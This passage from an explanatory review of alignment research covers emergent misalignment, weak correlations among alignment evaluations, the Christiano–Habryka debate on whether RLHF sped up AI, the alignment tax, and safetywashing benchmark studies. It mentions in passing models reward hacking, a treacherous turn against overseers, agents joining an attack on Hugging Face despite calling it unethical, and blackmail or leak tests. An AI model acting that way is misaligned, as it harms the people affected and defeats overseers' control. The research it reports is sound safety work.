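Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the second model's other behaviour deteriorated much less. In terms of the persona theory, training on bad advice changed the Assistant's character less in the second model. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the comparison. The first model had been through no reinforcement learning, so any long run of it might have had the same protective effect, whether or not it rewarded good behaviour.

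Alignment pretraining did worse in a similar test by Tice and colleagues, who report that it didn't protect their models against emergent misalignment. Perhaps a character learned from pretraining text is easier to change than one learned through reinforcement learning, but this is only a guess, because the two studies differ in many other ways, including the size of the models.

### A weak common factor

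If models' characters were good or bad as a whole, a model that did well on one alignment evaluation should do well on the others. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this with 33 alignment evaluations and 13 OpenAI models. For each pair of evaluations, they measured how similarly the two ranked the models, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

The average correlation was 0.107, which is very low but more than chance would produce, since shuffled scores gave averages between about −0.02 and 0.03. If a single pair of tests had this correlation, one ranking would account for about 1% of the variation in the other. Even two tests of reward hacking didn't correlate strongly with each other. Adjusting for the models' general capability lowered the average to 0.063.

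A developer therefore can't use a model's good score on one test as evidence of good character. For example, a developer who tests for sycophancy learns almost nothing about whether the model would commit sabotage.

This is consistent with the finding that the effects of training spread to other behaviours. The correlations describe how 13 existing models differ, and one company trained them all, probably with much the same safety data. Training could improve most behaviours at once even if the remaining differences between the models had separate causes. Both results fit a looser version of the persona theory, in which some traits go together and training can shift several of them, but many faults need separate attention.

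### Does capability or alignment generalise further?

These experiments bear on an older dispute. In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that capability generalises further than alignment. His main analogy is evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants. The intelligence it produced also works on physics and engineering, but people use it for their own ends, including to invent contraception. In the same way, an AI's abilities might suddenly extend far beyond its training while its good behaviour does not.

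Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that a model's values should hold up in situations that are too difficult for its skills. Millidge reasoned that it is usually easier to judge whether an outcome is good than to bring it about, and that a model learns a great deal about human values from pretraining text.

The health-only experiment supports Millidge's view, because a small amount of training in one field improved behaviour in others. The work on pretraining also supports it, by suggesting that base models already contain much of what an aligned character needs. Emergent misalignment only partly supports it. Dispositions do generalise widely, but these include bad dispositions learned from examples that developers may not notice. A model that can identify the right action may also fail to take it. In July, the agents called the attack on Hugging Face unethical but still joined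 it.

None of this refutes Soares, who was writing about a system whose abilities have leapt well beyond anything in its training, whereas every model in these studies faced tests that researchers could write and grade. The experiments also lack a common scale for comparing a gain in honesty with a gain in mathematics.

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the persona accounts for nearly everything an assistant does. If it does, a good character should also shape how the assistant uses new abilities. If heavy reinforcement learning instead builds goals that belong to no persona, the assistant could behave well in conversation but quite differently in long, difficult tasks. To test this, researchers could give a model a good character, train it much further on capability alone, and check whether the character still shaped what it did with its new abilities. Tice and colleagues found that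 the effects of alignment pretraining survived some harmless further training of this kind, but their models were far too small for tasks that would have seriously tested the character.

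## Is alignment research also capability research?

Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on beneficial traits, and it also got better at software engineering. If results like this are common, alignment researchers may be speeding up AI development and leaving less time to make more powerful systems safe. The debate has mainly been about RLHF, because researchers worried about safety helped develop it and companies then built products with it.

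Part of the dispute is about definitions. If capability research means anything that makes AI more useful, research that helps a model do what people want is capability research too. But it is only a small part of capability research, since faster chips and better training algorithms make models more capable without changing what they try to do. The rest of the dispute is about how much alignment work speeds up AI and whether its benefits justify the speedup.

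### Why Christiano worked on RLHF

Christiano (2023) defended his 2017–2020 work on RLHF, most of it done at OpenAI, in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He posted it on the forum LessWrong about two months after ChatGPT came out.

He starts from the view that the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences, then train it to take actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions to have problems because consequences are hard to judge and a model might behave well only until it could overpower its overseers, which he calls a treacherous turn.

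Christiano wanted to work on fixes for these problems. But before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in what would go wrong if it worked. He worked on RLHF partly to show that it was practical, so that research on the fixes could begin.

He also argues that many of the fixes use the same ingredients. Debate and recursive reward modelling, for example, both need a model that can learn from people's judgments. In debate, two AIs argue for different answers and a person judges between them. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people evaluate work that would be too hard to evaluate alone. A working system also gives researchers practical experience and lets them observe failures they could previously only argue about.

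### How much did RLHF speed up AI?

Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress at the time by a few tenths of a percent, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He thought that RLHF wasn't yet very important commercially, that imitating good responses worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF once it mattered.

He also thought holding it back would have gained less time than it seemed. People would have underestimated what language models could do and invested less for a while, then caught up quickly when they noticed their mistake. He preferred gradual progress to a sudden jump, partly because he expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous.

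In the replies to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that ChatGPT had just become a huge success and that RLHF was almost the only thing separating it from GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable because so many other things had also affected investment. Someone pointed out in reply that each of many causes can have a larger effect than one might expect. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each shift it by $10 billion, because the squares of their effects add up (100 × 10² = 100²). Each cause would then explain only 1% of the variance.

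The two disagreed less once Habryka explained that he was counting total AI investment of roughly $200 billion to $500 billion, of which an extra $10 billion would be 2% to 5%. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka thought 8 to 16 weeks was closer, because the extra money would go more directly towards building general AI and the release had set off a race between Microsoft and Google. If RLHF accounts for half of the effect, his estimate implies that it brought advanced AI forward by at least 4 to 8 weeks. These are rough guesses that neither man could test.

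The evidence on whether ChatGPT needed RLHF was slightly better. OpenAI had released two similar models in 2022, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. It trained the first to imitate outputs that reviewers had rated highly, and the second with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting the second was only modestly better. He attributed ChatGPT's success mostly to its free, convenient chat interface and to people not having noticed how much language models had improved.

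Habryka replied with the example of Sydney, the Bing chatbot that Microsoft released in February 2023. It seemed to have been trained without RLHF and behaved so badly that he considered it commercially unviable. The counterargument was that Microsoft had trained it poorly, since Sydney often repeated itself and text-davinci-002, which also had no RLHF, didn't. Another commenter suggested that the two methods produce similar good responses but that RLHF is better at preventing bad ones, which may matter more to a company deciding whether to release a product.

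This evidence can't show how much human feedback contributed, because text-davinci-002 also learned from human ratings. It can only help show whether reinforcement learning was a better way to use those ratings. Outsiders were also guessing about how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

Christiano and Habryka also could not settle whether others would have done the same work. Christiano argued that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which built ChatGPT, would have found RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had convinced him that it would speed up commercial AI.

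### Was it worth doing early?

Another critic argued that safety researchers either achieved nothing by developing RLHF, because other people would have developed it anyway, or are responsible for the progress in capabilities that followed. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner, and that any harm still has to be weighed against the benefits.

This answers the dilemma, but if RLHF arrived a year early, companies had an extra year to build products with it, just as alignment researchers had an extra year to build on it. The early start was worthwhile only if alignment researchers made better use of the time than companies did.

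Christiano gave what he considers the best argument that his work had little impact. Most follow-up work failed with models like GPT-3 and only began to succeed later. Debate and similar methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected before they became interesting. By this argument, researchers could have worked on methods suited to smaller models while they waited for someone else to develop RLHF.

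The same critic compared this kind of research to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Christiano replied that most of the experiments he had in mind carry no such risk. For example, researchers could train a weak model under an even weaker overseer and see whether it learns to behave well until it can take control. He thought a clear demonstration would persuade many machine learning researchers that stronger models might do the same, and would help them find ways to detect it.

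Someone else objected that building a convincing demonstration might require a new capability, such as a better way for an agent to explore its surroundings. Christiano accepts that some experiments are risky, such as fine-tuning a model to see how close it is to having a dangerous ability. He wants outsiders to oversee these experiments, because the people who choose to do risky work tend to be least worried about it.

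He doesn't claim that all work on RLHF helps. He asks researchers to show that their work addresses an important failure, rather than rely on a "vague association" between progress in RLHF and progress in alignment.

### Should alignment researchers look for methods that sell?

Some alignment researchers go further than Christiano and treat the commercial benefit as an advantage. They argue that companies will keep building more capable models whatever safety researchers do, so a safety method that makes models worse will struggle to compete. They say a method that makes models better has a "negative alignment tax", and that companies will adopt it out of self-interest. In the best case, a method would remove the danger and improve performance so much that no company could compete without it.

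RLHF is the usual example of alignment work that improved capabilities. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide to projects that serve both goals, calls it the most prominent case. The guide encourages capabilities researchers to take up alignment because it is relatively unexplored, involves basic machine learning problems and can make a product launch possible.

Critics reply that people use "tax" for several quantities, and that a negative value for one is weak evidence about the others. Suppose a base model scores 50 on a test of useful work, and 77 after training for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The tax is negative when measured against the base model, but it would be positive when measured against a model trained only for helpfulness that scored above 77.

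| Alternative to the safe model | Its score | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| The base model | 50 | −27 |
| The same base model trained only for helpfulness | 80 | 3 |
| The best model the same budget could buy without safety work | 82 | 5 |

All three can be true of the same model, but only the last two show what a company would lose by training it to be harmless. A fourth meaning, which matters most to people worried about catastrophe, is how much harder it is to build a safe version of a very powerful AI than a dangerous one. No test of a current model measures that difference, and it could be large even if every alignment method so far had improved performance.

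The adoption argument therefore works only if a company can't separate the useful part of a method from the safe part. RLHF lets a company separate them, and Bai and colleagues did so when they trained assistants for helpfulness alone. Companies still have a commercial reason to include harmlessness data, since a chatbot that behaves like Sydney is hard to sell. But that reason covers only failures that customers notice, and a treacherous turn would by definition stay hidden until it was too late.

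### Testing whether a safety score measures general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace these arguments with measurements. The title means presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. A company could do this without lying if scores on the safety benchmark it used rose whenever models became more capable.

They first gave each model a single capability score. They collected results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths and language, and put them in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted more just because its scores were more spread out. A standard method called principal component analysis then found the weighting of the benchmarks that best separated the models. This weighting is PC₁, and model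 i's score is the weighted sum of its results:

capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

A single score accounted for 70.8% of the variance among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

Next, they measured how similarly the capability score and each safety benchmark ranked the models, using Spearman's correlation:

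1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. This version of the formula assumes no ties. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for capability and 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5 for safety. The squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 0.9. If the models ranked 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4 for safety instead, the sum would be 14 and the correlation 0.3.

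Ren and colleagues treated any correlation under 40% as low, while capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. A safety benchmark with a similar correlation to the capability score is about as closely tied to general ability as an ordinary capability test.

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study were highly correlated with capability, including two common measures of alignment with human preferences. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, had a correlation of 78.7% with capability and 79.8% with the amount of computing used in training. For Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' responses, the correlations were 62.1% and 61.5%.

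These results make sense if "aligned" means doing what the user wants, since people usually want a correct and well-written answer. They show that a company can improve this kind of alignment score by training a bigger model, so it shouldn't present that improvement as evidence of safety in the wider sense.

Other benchmarks did not simply improve with capability. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses the data for a set it calls "safetywashing-proof". The set includes one test of sycophancy, three of bias, three of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), and MACHIAVELLI, which measures power-seeking and harmful choices in text adventure games. Many of these benchmarks had very low correlations with each other, although the three jailbreak tests agreed closely.

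A low correlation with capability doesn't make a safety benchmark good, since random scores would also have a low correlation. Ren and colleagues accept this, and recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability so that others can take it into account.

### Newer versions of the test

Later studies found that the answer depends heavily on what a benchmark measures and how researchers score it. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one, R-Judge, the model reads records of an agent's actions and labels each safe or unsafe. The table shows how the scores from three ways of scoring the same answers correlated with scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, and GPQA, the science test.

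| R-Judge measure | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1, the official score | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Average accuracy on safe and unsafe records | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Accuracy on safe records only | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Under the 40% rule, R-Judge counts as a measure of general ability in the first two rows but not in the third. The official score has another flaw. It combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right, so a model that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690. That is higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

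Wang and colleagues also found that small samples of models can be very misleading. Across seven models, accuracy on R-Judge's safe records had a correlation of −0.64 with refusal of harmful tasks on another benchmark, AgentHarm, which suggested a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws produced a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

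More capable models did worse on one test, which put them in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak information. The correlation between general knowledge and avoiding this behaviour was −0.44. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models working as agents tend towards dangerous behaviour, found almost no relationship between capability and safety. Its safety score had a correlation of about 0.10 with a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, so popularity with users barely predicts how safely a model acts.

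Safety may not be a single quantity that can be compared with capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those for the same capability ranked models consistently, while those for refusal, bias or detecting unsafe content often didn't. Each of these labels may cover several different things, so the paper doesn't attribute the inconsistency to poor design.

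### What correlations across models can't show

These correlations don't measure how a training method changes a model. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 for capability and 30, 50 and 70 for safety. A new method adds 20 points to each model's safety score and leaves capability unchanged. The correlation is perfect before and after, because the models are still in the same order. Someone judging by the correlation would conclude that the safety benchmark measures only capability, even though the method raised every model's safety score without making it more capable.

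Capability and safety can also be correlated when capability has no effect on safety. The companies that can afford the largest models may also do the most safety training, which would make the largest models the safest. In practice, the correlation depends on which companies are included. When Wang and colleagues left out one developer at a time, their correlation of 0.02 changed to values between −0.22 and 0.39.

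Rank correlations don't measure the size of an effect either. If safety scores rose only from 50 to 52 between the weakest model and the strongest, with each more capable model scoring higher than the last, the correlation would be 100%, even though the strongest model would be barely safer than the weakest.

A further problem for RLHF is that Ren and colleagues analysed base models and chat models separately. This is sensible when comparing benchmarks, but the effect of post-training is the difference between a base model and the chat model made from it, which neither correlation measures.

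Before-and-after tests of a single model, like those used to measure the alignment tax, would not settle the dispute between Christiano and Habryka. Such tests can measure a method's effect on that model, but the two men disagreed about its effect on the industry, which depends on how soon someone else would have invented the method and how much companies invested because it worked.
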